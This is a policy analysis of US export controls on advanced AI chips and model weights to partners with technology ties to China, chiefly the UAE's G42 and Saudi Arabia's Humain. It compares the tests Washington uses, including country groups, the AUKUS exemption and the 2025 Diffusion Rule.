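# Can the United States Rely on Partners with Close Technology Ties to China to Protect AI Chips and Information?

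## What has to be protected, and why a partner's ties to China matter

The United States limits exports of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly to keep them from China's military and Chinese AI companies. But it sells those chips to friendly countries that buy telecom equipment from China, invest there and do research with Chinese institutions, and it shares some of the knowledge behind the chips with them. American officials, legislators and analysts disagree about whether these countries can keep the technology from reaching China.

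The most debated case is G42, an AI company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. It once ran its data centers partly on hardware from Huawei, the Chinese telecom company that Washington has restricted since 2019. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued in November 2025, cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. Such chips are to go to Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt campus that would be the largest of its kind outside the United States (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

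Other companies owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still work with China. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by four researchers who visited the country in late 2024, reports that the state-owned telecom company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024. (The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs but had no say in the text.) So the safety of the chips depends on more than what G42 has discarded.

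Six other partners raise versions of the same problem. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received the same 35,000-chip approval as G42 and has said it plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Singapore is a trading hub where many companies book chip orders but take delivery elsewhere. Malaysia has a fast-growing cluster of data centers and an older chip packaging and testing industry. Israel designs chips and exports defense technology, and its arms sales to China have caused serious quarrels with Washington. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips, and much of the island's electronics industry has factories in mainland China. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make the fast memory that AI chips need and also run large memory plants in China.

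### What there is to lose

The chips are the most visible asset. Developers train AI models on tens of thousands of them at once, and the CSIS researchers estimated that a 100-megawatt data center holds 50,000 to 60,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. They estimated that the chips alone cost $20 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt. In early 2025, they judged that China's difficulty was quantity as much as quality, because its manufacturers could not produce advanced AI chips at the scale that large data centers need. A few thousand smuggled chips are therefore useful to a Chinese laboratory, and a steady supply would be much more useful.

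Technical information about how to design and make chips includes design files, manufacturing recipes and the practical experience of engineers who know why a production line fails. Taiwan, South Korea and Israel have plenty of it. The Gulf states mostly buy finished hardware, so they have much less of it to leak.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The United States has regulated weights only intermittently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's client note, records that the Commerce Department extended controls to weights in January 2025, then told its officers in May not to enforce the rule.

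Computing time also has to be protected. A company that rents a cluster for three months can use the chips without owning them. If it trains a model in that time, it keeps the weights when the rental ends, and nobody can take back the computation.

### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control goods that have both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a license, meaning permission for a particular sale, depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

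The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Group A:5 gets the most favorable treatment, and its members qualify for more license exceptions than other countries do. A license exception lets an exporter who meets set conditions ship a controlled item without applying for a license each time. The D groups cover countries of concern. D:4 relates to missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

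In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. But BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips unless the final recipient and every end user are either UAE government agencies or companies that BIS has listed by name. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list, but their approval lapses on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts. According to *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rule widens access to license exceptions but leaves the underlying controls in place, so press reports that the UAE could now buy controlled goods without a license were too simple.

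Some export controls, most famously the Entity List, apply to particular buyers wherever they are. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) explains that the list identifies parties whose activities are, or could be, contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, and that exports to them typically need a license. It includes companies in friendly countries. The 29 entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) included nine in Turkey and one in the UAE. A broader control on AI chips is based on ownership. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to supply these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, which includes a Chinese company's subsidiary in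 Singapore.

US jurisdiction over an item also continues after it leaves the country. If a buyer in Dubai sends a controlled server on to a third country, that is a reexport, and it can need a US license just as the original sale did. Passing the server to someone else inside the UAE is an in-country transfer, which falls under similar rules. Under the rules on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page, even an item that was made abroad and never entered the United States can fall under the EAR because its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS created one such rule in August 2020 for transactions involving Huawei, according to Akin Gump's law firm note *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions*.

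Legal obligations still apply to the server once it is abroad, but no American official travels with it. BIS can conduct an end-use check, a visit to confirm that an item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as the buyer said, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE for such work. Otherwise, it relies on the seller's records, the data center operator, and the host country's customs service and courts.

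### Four ways the technology can get out

Chips can be physically diverted to China. A broker orders servers for a data center in another country, takes delivery, and ships them on, perhaps through a second company with new paperwork. This is the pattern in the Southeast Asian smuggling cases, and it needs no help from the host government. A large port handles an enormous volume of electronics, and a crate of AI servers looks much like a crate of ordinary ones. A government is negligent if it has no law against such reexports or never inspects shipments. Complicity is the likely explanation only when the quantities are large and the owner is close to the state. It is hard to see, for example, how tens of thousands of chips could leave a flagship campus in Abu Dhabi without officials noticing.

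Through remote access, a customer in China can run its work on chips in a data center in Malaysia or the Gulf without moving the hardware. Until November 2026 this was lawful in most cases, because the rules governed where chips went and who received them, so a host government that allowed it was breaking no promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries," according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes the rule as requiring data centers to have a license for controlled chips that they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.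 Enforcement depends first on the operator knowing who its customers really are. A government rarely sees private cloud contracts, and a Chinese company could hide its identity from both the operator and the government by renting through a shell company in a third country.

Theft of weights or technical files requires even less from the host. A hacker breaks in from outside, or an employee copies files he can already reach, and the originals stay in place. The CSIS researchers say that commercial data centers guard mainly against criminals and breaches of privacy. They cite an analysis by the research organization RAND that protecting model weights takes much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers currently have, in the United States as well as in the UAE. That weakens the argument for singling out partners, because a well-run data center in Abu Dhabi could lose weights to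 Chinese intelligence for the same reasons as one in Virginia. A host government adds to the danger when it tolerates untrusted equipment or poor vetting near the machines. It could also quietly let in a foreign intelligence service, which would probably look like an ordinary hack from the outside.

The last route is through people and companies, as when an engineer takes a job with a Chinese competitor, a joint venture trains its Chinese partner's staff, or a university laboratory shares its methods with a visiting team. US law covers part of this. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export," even if it happens inside the United States. Yet Washington approves most such releases to Chinese nationals. BIS denied three of 482 licenses in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much useful experience also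 falls outside the controls, so an engineer who takes it to a new employer may break no law. The host government can be unaware of these transfers, but it has in effect chosen to take the risk when a state university or state-owned company signs the partnership.

### Which ties to China open which route

"Ties to China" is a loose phrase, and the argument goes wrong when people treat every tie as evidence of the same danger.

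| Kind of tie | Typical form | Routes it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom networks | Huawei equipment in mobile networks or near data centers | Theft, through the equipment or the people who maintain it |
| Cloud | Chinese cloud companies that operate locally or rent local capacity | Remote access; theft where they share buildings or networks |
| Investment | Chinese owners of local firms; local funds with stakes in Chinese firms | Diversion or remote access through affiliated buyers; know-how through joint ventures |
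| Research | Joint laboratories and visiting scholars | Know-how; remote access if the partners share a cluster |
| Staff | Technical employees with obligations to Chinese firms or agencies; engineers who leave for Chinese firms | Know-how; theft by an insider |
| Military cooperation | Joint exercises, training and arms sales | Know-how about American equipment |

Telecom ties get the most attention, and the UAE shows why they are hard to isolate. In 2022 e& and Huawei launched a joint platform for running cloud services at the edge of the 5G network, months after e& had launched a similar one with Microsoft. As of 2021, e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company that builds Microsoft's AI data centers in the country. Somebody therefore has to check whether Huawei equipment connects to American servers, though these ties don't prove that it does. CSIS could not tell from public statements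 how far Huawei's work for e& might affect American-run data centers.

Investment ties to China vary in how much risk they carry. The UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42, oversees Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that advertises a fund whose largest holding is the Chinese technology company Alibaba. That passive stake gives Alibaba no access to chips or information. Saudi joint ventures with Alibaba and the Chinese AI company SenseTime deserve more attention, because engineers in a joint venture work together and the partners may share infrastructure. Military ties can also matter, though less directly. When the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, the worry was that Chinese pilots might learn about Western combat aircraft. That has little to do with chips, but it is relevant to how carefully a partner guards what it knows.

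Based on the table, removing Huawei equipment from a data center reduces the risk of theft but does almost nothing about diversion or remote access. Diversion hardly depends on political ties, since a smuggler needs a busy port and a plausible buyer. Diversion through Singapore could continue even if the country cut every official technology link with China.

### Willingness, ability and detectability

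Ties to China also give Beijing influence over a partner government's decisions, apart from any technical access. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by the Emirati government's estimate, and one Emirati strategist told the CSIS researchers that complete decoupling was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. Such ties can affect whether a government is willing to protect American technology when doing so would harm its relations with China. That willingness can change. Emirati officials said repeatedly that they were prepared to separate from China in AI because they saw the United States as the technological leader, which implies that they might reconsider if the United States lost its lead.

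A willing partner may still lack the ability to protect chips and information. A government may sincerely want to stop smuggling but have too few trained customs officers, or want secure data centers but lack engineers who can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Promises and divestments are evidence of willingness but very weak evidence of ability. In the UAE, the researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft and found security that looked consistent with normal commercial practice. They could not fully verify G42's wider claims, and normal commercial practice is a lower standard than the threat requires.

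Detectability is whether Washington would find out if protection failed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical methods for monitoring chips, Ansari (2026) argues that export controls assume regulators can verify how buyers use chips after the sale, spot diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The rule of November 2026 added a legal duty to get a license for remote access, but that duty does not by itself let anyone see who is using the machines.

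Good detection can make up for some unwillingness, because a government that expects to be caught and lose its chip supply has a reason to enforce rules it dislikes. It helps less when a government lacks the means to comply. The end-use check, the US government's traditional instrument, works very unevenly across the four routes. An inspector who visits can discover missing chips by counting servers and comparing serial numbers. If a Chinese company is renting the chips, every server will be in its place, and the inspector will need customer records and usage logs to learn anything more. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. When an engineer moves to a competitor, his knowledge may show up years later in a better Chinese chip, with no way to prove where it came from.

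## The tests Washington uses to judge whether a country can protect technology

The US government uses several procedures to decide whether another country can protect American technology. The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups to regulate exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department decides whether a country can receive arms without a license for each shipment, and the Defense Department leads a separate system for sharing classified military information. Officials built these systems largely to control weapons and military secrets. Washington now applies parts of them to AI chips, which has produced some odd results.

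### The EAR country groups

The table in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into columns. Exporters use it mainly to check whether a license exception may cover a sale, and secondarily to identify countries of concern, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*.

| Column | What it records | Who decides |
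|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Wassenaar Arrangement: conventional arms and dual-use goods | Regime members, with exceptions made by BIS |
| A:2 | Missile Technology Control Regime: missiles and drones | Regime members, with exceptions made by BIS |
| A:3 | Australia Group: chemical and biological weapons | Regime members |
| A:4 | Nuclear Suppliers Group: nuclear goods | Regime members, with exceptions made by BIS |
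| A:5 | Widest use of License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) | BIS |
| A:6 | Narrower use of the same exception | BIS |
| D:1 to D:4 | National security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns | BIS |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | State Department |

The regimes in A:1 to A:4 are informal arrangements in which member governments agree on lists of sensitive goods and then control those goods under their own laws. STA, the main benefit of A:5, covers many controlled items, including some military ones.

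BIS leaves some members of export control regimes out of the corresponding country groups. China, Russia and Belarus belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but BIS excludes all three from A:4. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743* also lists Russia as a Wassenaar member, but Russia is not in A:1.

Regime membership is mostly evidence of a country's written law, because members promise to control the items on the regimes' lists. It also reflects diplomacy, since existing members admit new ones by consensus. Taiwan has no marks in A:1 to A:4, mainly because most governments do not recognize it as a state. India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China has opposed its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Neither gap is much evidence of how well customs officers and prosecutors enforce export controls. The United States also wrote its AI chip controls outside all four regimes,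 so membership does not oblige even a full member to stop an Nvidia server from being shipped to China.

The D columns have a different weakness, because D:2 to D:4 deal mainly with weapons programs, including weapons a country might build for itself. While the UAE was in D:4, for example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati trade show, according to the Federal Register notice on the UAE. That restriction has little to do with whether a data center is safe from Chinese intelligence.

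BIS also uses the missile technology column, D:4, to decide which countries need licenses for AI chips. In July 2026, it was enforcing the license requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 but not in A:5 or A:6, so its buyers needed licenses. Israel is also in D:4, but it was exempt because it is in A:6. Malaysia is in neither Group A nor Group D, so its buyers didn't need licenses on this basis, even though its data center boom was obviously attractive to smugglers.

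In November 2026, BIS dealt with this problem outside the country groups. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Singapore is in A:6, and Brazil belongs to the missile and nuclear regimes. Turkey is in A:5 and belongs to all four regimes, yet BIS put several parties there on the Entity List in 2025. A favorable entry in the table is therefore weak evidence that goods stay where exporters send them.

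BIS can also change a country's classification quickly. Its UAE rule did not need congressional approval, and it took effect without a public comment period because the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, exempts such rules from that requirement.

### Comparable controls: Australia and the United Kingdom

Arms exports fall under the Arms Export Control Act, which the State Department administers. Section 38(j) of the act, in the U.S. Code, allows the President to exempt a whole country from arms licensing if it signs a binding agreement and adopts export controls "at least comparable to United States law, regulation, and policy." The section then says what the country's rules must require:

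- prior written US approval before anyone sends American defense items on to a third country
- binding commitments from every end user about use and retransfer
- a procedure like a watchlist, and full cooperation with US law enforcement, including background information on companies and their employees
- a list of controlled defense items that covers everything exported under the exemption

It adds five more elements that the agreement "should" include, among them controls on technology sent by phone or electronically, and penalties for violations.

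In December 2023, Congress wrote a special version of this test for Australia and the United Kingdom, the other members of the AUKUS defense partnership. *FY2024 NDAA, Title XIII, Subtitle B* (2023), available in AGORA, an archive of AI-related laws, gave the President 120 days to certify to two congressional committees whether each country had "a system of export controls comparable to those of the United States" and a matching exemption for American exports. If a country fell short, the President had to tell the committees which requirements it had not met and what it needed to do, and then reassess it at least every 120 days.

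The positive finding came on August 15, 2024, almost eight months after the law passed. Australia had first introduced new controls on deemed exports, reexports and services, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*. Britain accepted some unusual conditions in an exchange of diplomatic notes published by the UK Government (2024). The State Department must approve the process by which Britain chooses the companies and people that can use the exemption. If a British court interprets the relevant law differently from the agreed description, Britain must notify the United States within two weeks. The State Department (2024) wrote the exemption into its arms regulations on August 20 and has since made it final, with changes.

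This is the most demanding public test of a country's written law, and Washington applied it to two of its closest allies. It measures enforcement capacity less well, because it specifies the rules and penalties a country must have but sets no minimum for inspectors, checks or prosecutions. Even after the finding, the exemption does not cover long-range rockets, chemical and biological agents, or any company that both governments have not approved. It also expires after 15 years unless the Secretary of State renews it. The statute lets Canada have an exemption without such an agreement, which suggests that a long enough alliance can substitute for the test.

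Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a license exception that BIS created when it restricted quantum computers, advanced chipmaking tools and a new type of transistor. The exception, called "implemented export controls," benefits countries that have put equivalent controls on the same items. For chipmaking know-how, this is a more useful test than membership in an export control regime, because it compares countries' laws on that specific technology.

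### Classified military information

The National Disclosure Policy, known as NDP-1, governs when US agencies can release classified military information to foreign governments. *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information*, from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages government arms sales, says the policy contains "specific disclosure criteria and limitations." According to a handbook chapter archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the Secretary of Defense issues the policy with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Energy and the head of US intelligence, and an interagency committee manages it. The committee also surveys foreign recipients on site to assess whether they can give the information the protection it needs.

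The central test, set by the Defense Department's directive on foreign disclosure, is whether the recipient will give the information substantially the same degree of security as the United States does. The directive separates intent from capability more clearly than any other formal test. A government shows intent partly by signing a security agreement, and officials judge its capability through surveys, embassy assessments and intelligence reports. Political alignment also counts, because a release must serve American foreign policy. The release must also bring the United States a benefit worth the information it gives up.

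The usual agreement is a General Security of Military Information Agreement. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets to an equivalent standard, not to share them with a third country without permission, and to report any loss or compromise. India signed one in 2002, sixteen years before it entered A:5. The reporting duty helps detect losses only if the recipient notices them and is willing to admit them.

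NDP-1 has two large limitations for AI technology. The release levels for each country are not public, so outsiders cannot learn how the UAE or Saudi Arabia has scored. The policy also covers only classified military information, which normally excludes commercial AI chips and the weights of a private company's model. The most thorough test of a country's security therefore does not apply to most of what Washington is now sending to the Gulf.

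A country that qualifies under one system may still face restrictions under another. The AUKUS law required the Pentagon to plan to reduce its use of the marking that bars release to all foreign nationals, and to assess whether it could hire more disclosure officers to speed up transfers to Australia and Britain. Congress evidently expected that the licensing exemption alone would leave a lot of information unshared.

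### Practical indicators

Whether chips stay in a country depends on much more than its laws and legal status, so its government's actions are also worth examining.

The first test is whether the country has a **national export-control law**. Without one, a broker who reexports a server to China may be breaking American law but not local law, so the local police have no reason to act. This test doesn't measure how often the country enforces its law.

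**Transshipment control** is the ability to inspect and stop goods that pass through a port or free zone on their way elsewhere. It is the most relevant measure of capacity for Singapore and the UAE. It requires trained customs officers as well as legal powers.

**End-use checks** provide evidence about access and a country's record. Delays or refusals by the host government are also evidence. A passed check is good evidence that the chips were in place on the day of the visit, but much weaker evidence that they stayed there over the following month. The results also depend on which sites BIS chose, so a high pass rate among well-known companies may be a poor guide to small brokers.

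**Prosecutions** are hard to interpret. A country may have none because there is no smuggling or because no one is looking for it. Many prosecutions suggest a smuggling problem, but also a government that acts on it, which is arguably a better sign than no prosecutions at all. Whether the authorities opened cases themselves or only after an American request, and whether they have ever charged anyone with political connections, are more useful details.

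**Investment screening** is a government's review of foreign buyers of sensitive companies. Of these indicators, it is the most likely to reveal Chinese ownership. Washington's own screening also depends partly on whether a company is approved to receive American exports. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies approved under the new UAE rule will have to make fewer mandatory filings with the US committee that reviews foreign investments when they buy into American businesses.

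**A resident export control officer** makes Washington more likely to find out about a failure. The officer can visit sites at short notice and get to know local customs officials, but needs the host government's consent to work and sees only a fraction of the trade.

BIS used some of these indicators when it promoted the UAE. The Federal Register notice calls the country a regional leader in applying strategic trade controls and mentions the resident American officer. It gives no figures for checks passed, shipments stopped or people prosecuted, so a reader cannot test the claim. BIS promises to look more closely at individual Emirati companies that want approval, including at their "compliance capabilities and track record."

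The November 2026 rule makes a country's record count more directly. BIS says it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the new chip controls. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a downgrade of the country's export-control status. This is close to a test of a government's willingness to enforce the controls, although it can be hard to tell whether a government is tolerating evasion or failing to notice it.

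### Whether any test asks about ties to China

No column in the country groups records a partner's ties to China. China's place in D:5 affects sales to China, but a partner that buys Huawei equipment or sends its air force to train in Xinjiang keeps the same marks. Removing the equipment would not improve its marks.

Section 38(j) of the arms-export law says that an agreement "should" cover, among other things, cooperation with US agencies, "including intelligence agencies," against third countries' attempts to acquire defense items they could not lawfully get. But the AUKUS provision lists the required elements by number and omits this one. Congress may have thought it unnecessary for Australia and the United Kingdom, which already share so much intelligence with the United States. If Congress copied the AUKUS wording for a partner without that history, it would leave out the element most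 relevant to China.

The surveys under the National Disclosure Policy could cover Chinese equipment, staff and intelligence activity, and they probably do. Because the findings are secret, nobody outside government can say how much weight officials give to these ties.

BIS checks buyers for ties to China by requiring a license for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that the requirement also covers companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries. Because this is a test of ownership, state-owned e& passes despite its agreement with Huawei. A Malaysian data center with Malaysian owners also passes, even if most of its customers are Chinese.

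The remote access rule partly closes that second gap. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories now have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. So the tests that cover ties to China apply to companies, and whoever is deciding has to judge a host government's own relations with Beijing.

### Four countries compared

The table below shows the public results for the UAE, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The entries for India, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the same in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) and in the country groups as of August 2026.

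| Test | UAE | India | Israel | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control regimes (A:1 to A:4) | None | Wassenaar, missile technology, Australia Group | None | None |
| Favorable group | A:5, with STA for approved entities only | A:5 | A:6 | None |
| Groups of concern | None since July 2026; D:3 and D:4 before | None | D:2, D:3 and D:4 | D:3 and D:4 |
| License for AI chips, July 2026 (buyers without a Chinese parent) | Yes, except for approved entities | No | No | Yes |
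| Arms-export exemption for comparable controls | No | No | No | No |
| National Disclosure Policy | Levels not public | Levels not public | Levels not public | Levels not public |

The UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the four regimes; the other 37 each belong to at least three. It is also the only A:5 country with a footnote restricting its use of STA, which is "only available to approved entities in the UAE." In effect, BIS has given the UAE A:5 status but decides company by company who can use it.

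India took a more conventional route to A:5. BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) moved it there from A:6, citing its membership in export control regimes and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which Washington had granted in 2016. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Elevates India to Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 Status*, a law firm's note, credited India with joining all four regimes, but BIS has never marked it as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Three memberships were not enough by themselves, since Mexico and South Africa each have three and remain in A:6.

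Israel shows that a close alliance is not enough either. Its military relationship with the United States is older and deeper than India's or the UAE's, yet Israel has three marks of concern, including one for nuclear technology. Like Israel, India has nuclear weapons and has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has no nuclear mark. It is hard to find a consistent rule about protecting technology that explains both entries.

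Before July 2026, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had identical entries, with marks in D:3 and D:4 and none in Group A. Neither has joined an export control regime since. In explaining its decision in the UAE's favor, BIS first cited military cooperation against Iran, the country's 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner, its role as a trading hub and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS then turned to export controls, describing the decision as recognition of the UAE's "commitment to implementing effective export controls." That is a lower standard than the finding of comparability that Australia and Britain needed.

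Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026), a law firm's commentary, welcomes the change, arguing that the old rules treated a security partner "on paper, like a serious diversion risk." But a security partner can also be a diversion risk, because a busy port attracts smugglers regardless of its government's policy on Iran. Four months later, BIS named Singapore, a longstanding security partner, as a diversion risk.

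## How the bar for AI chips has been set, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023, the United States has required a license for advanced AI chips bound for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Over the next three years, Washington repeatedly changed what buyers had to do to get them. At different points it asked Gulf companies to give up Huawei equipment, prepared a national quota, sought investment in American data centers and accepted an offer to monitor a cluster. It has now given G42 a deadline to become an American company.

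### The license requirement reaches the Gulf

In October 2022, BIS issued its first AI chip controls, aimed mainly at China. A year later it extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, partly to stop Chinese companies from buying the same chips through third countries. The extension covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they were in D:4.

The requirement did not cap the number of chips. An American exporter applied for each sale, and the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments could each object or ask for conditions. For G42, the obstacle was its ties to China. The company removed Huawei equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft received a board seat and, under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments,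 the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

These conditions directly addressed one company's ties to China, which none of the country groups do. But the auditor had invested $1.5 billion in G42, so it had a reason to want G42 to keep its access to chips.

### The Diffusion Rule: quotas and published conditions

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this case-by-case approach with a worldwide system that became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the rule as a set of controls on chips and some model weights, with new license exceptions.

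The rule divided the world into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. A small set of close allies, including Taiwan and South Korea, faced almost no restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced the tightest restrictions. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia, were in the middle group. BIS would presume approval for a country in this group until its purchases between 2025 and 2027 reached 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), and presume denial after that, according to *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

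TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, by the figure that the hardware site 3DTested uses. The conversion is then:

- one H100: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP
- one country's allocation: 790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) rounds a country's basic allocation to 50,000 chips. A country that bought newer, faster chips would have used up its allocation with fewer of them. The basic allocation would have filled roughly one 100-megawatt data center, and the campus now planned in Abu Dhabi is fifty times that size.

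There were two main ways to get more chips. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's allocation. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user," a data center operator that BIS had vetted in advance. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), another law firm's note, describes two versions of this status. A company from a top-tier country could put up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle-tier country. A company from a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the basic allocation for its whole country.

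In return, a company such as G42 would have had to make verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. Its purchases would then not have counted toward the national cap, according to an earlier Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis.

This arrangement tied the number of chips to a published security standard more clearly than any other in this period. The cap also limited how many chips a country could lose if monitoring failed. But the rule was crude, giving Switzerland and Saudi Arabia the same allocation although nobody thought they posed the same risk. It also irritated friendly governments that had never had a smuggling problem.

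### May 2025: from quotas to a deal

The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule but left a worldwide license requirement for AI chips in the regulations. The Federal Register notice on the UAE shows that this requirement was still there in July 2026, although BIS enforced it only selectively. A later administration could presumably revive it without writing a new rule.

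The decision to end the Diffusion Rule removed a quota on Israel, Singapore and Malaysia before the quota took effect. The Gulf states still needed licenses under the 2023 controls, so the decision did not by itself bring them any chips.

Two days later, with President Trump in Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an AI partnership and unveiled the planned five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. The preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42, according to press reports collected in Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. The annual total would have been ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for three years.

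In return, the UAE promised to match its AI data centers at home with investments in American ones. It had already pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. The agreement also included terms on protecting technology. Bloomberg's Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the US agreements with both Gulf countries included provisions against diversion to adversaries, citing people familiar with them.

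Money spent on a data center in Texas does not secure a server in Abu Dhabi. It might make the Emirati government more careful, because the government would have more to lose in a dispute with Washington, so the spending is at best evidence that the government is willing to protect the chips.

The deal was also slow to deliver chips. BIS first approved American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in the UAE. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would ship Nvidia's best chips there, although President Trump had said those chips would not leave the United States, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Microsoft's president said his company had to meet "very strict conditions." Emirati companies were still waiting for chips.

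### November 2025: 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain on identical terms.

The license lets each company buy "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s. Hawkins reports that the limit is measured in computing power, so a company could buy a larger number of weaker chips. It is also unclear what counts as one GB300. NVIDIA describes the previous model, the GB200, as a "superchip" that joins two AI processors to an ordinary one, and the GB300 has the same design. If one GB300 means one superchip, each company can buy 70,000 AI processors.

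Estimates of how much power the approved chips would use differ. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts and 70,000 about 140. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of the Gulf deals, gives a figure of 100 megawatts. G42's chief executive said that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts into service. Even the lowest of these figures represents more computing capacity than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation, because a GB300 is several times as powerful as an H100.

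The approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not publish. Hawkins's sources declined to describe them. G42 (2025) says that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, will govern the chips and has approval under Commerce Department guidelines. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, urged Washington to publish the requirements so that other buyers would know what to aim for. Until the department publishes them, outsiders cannot judge whether the requirements are stricter than the Diffusion Rule's.

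Officials may have cared about more than security. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Deliveries were also slow, and by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

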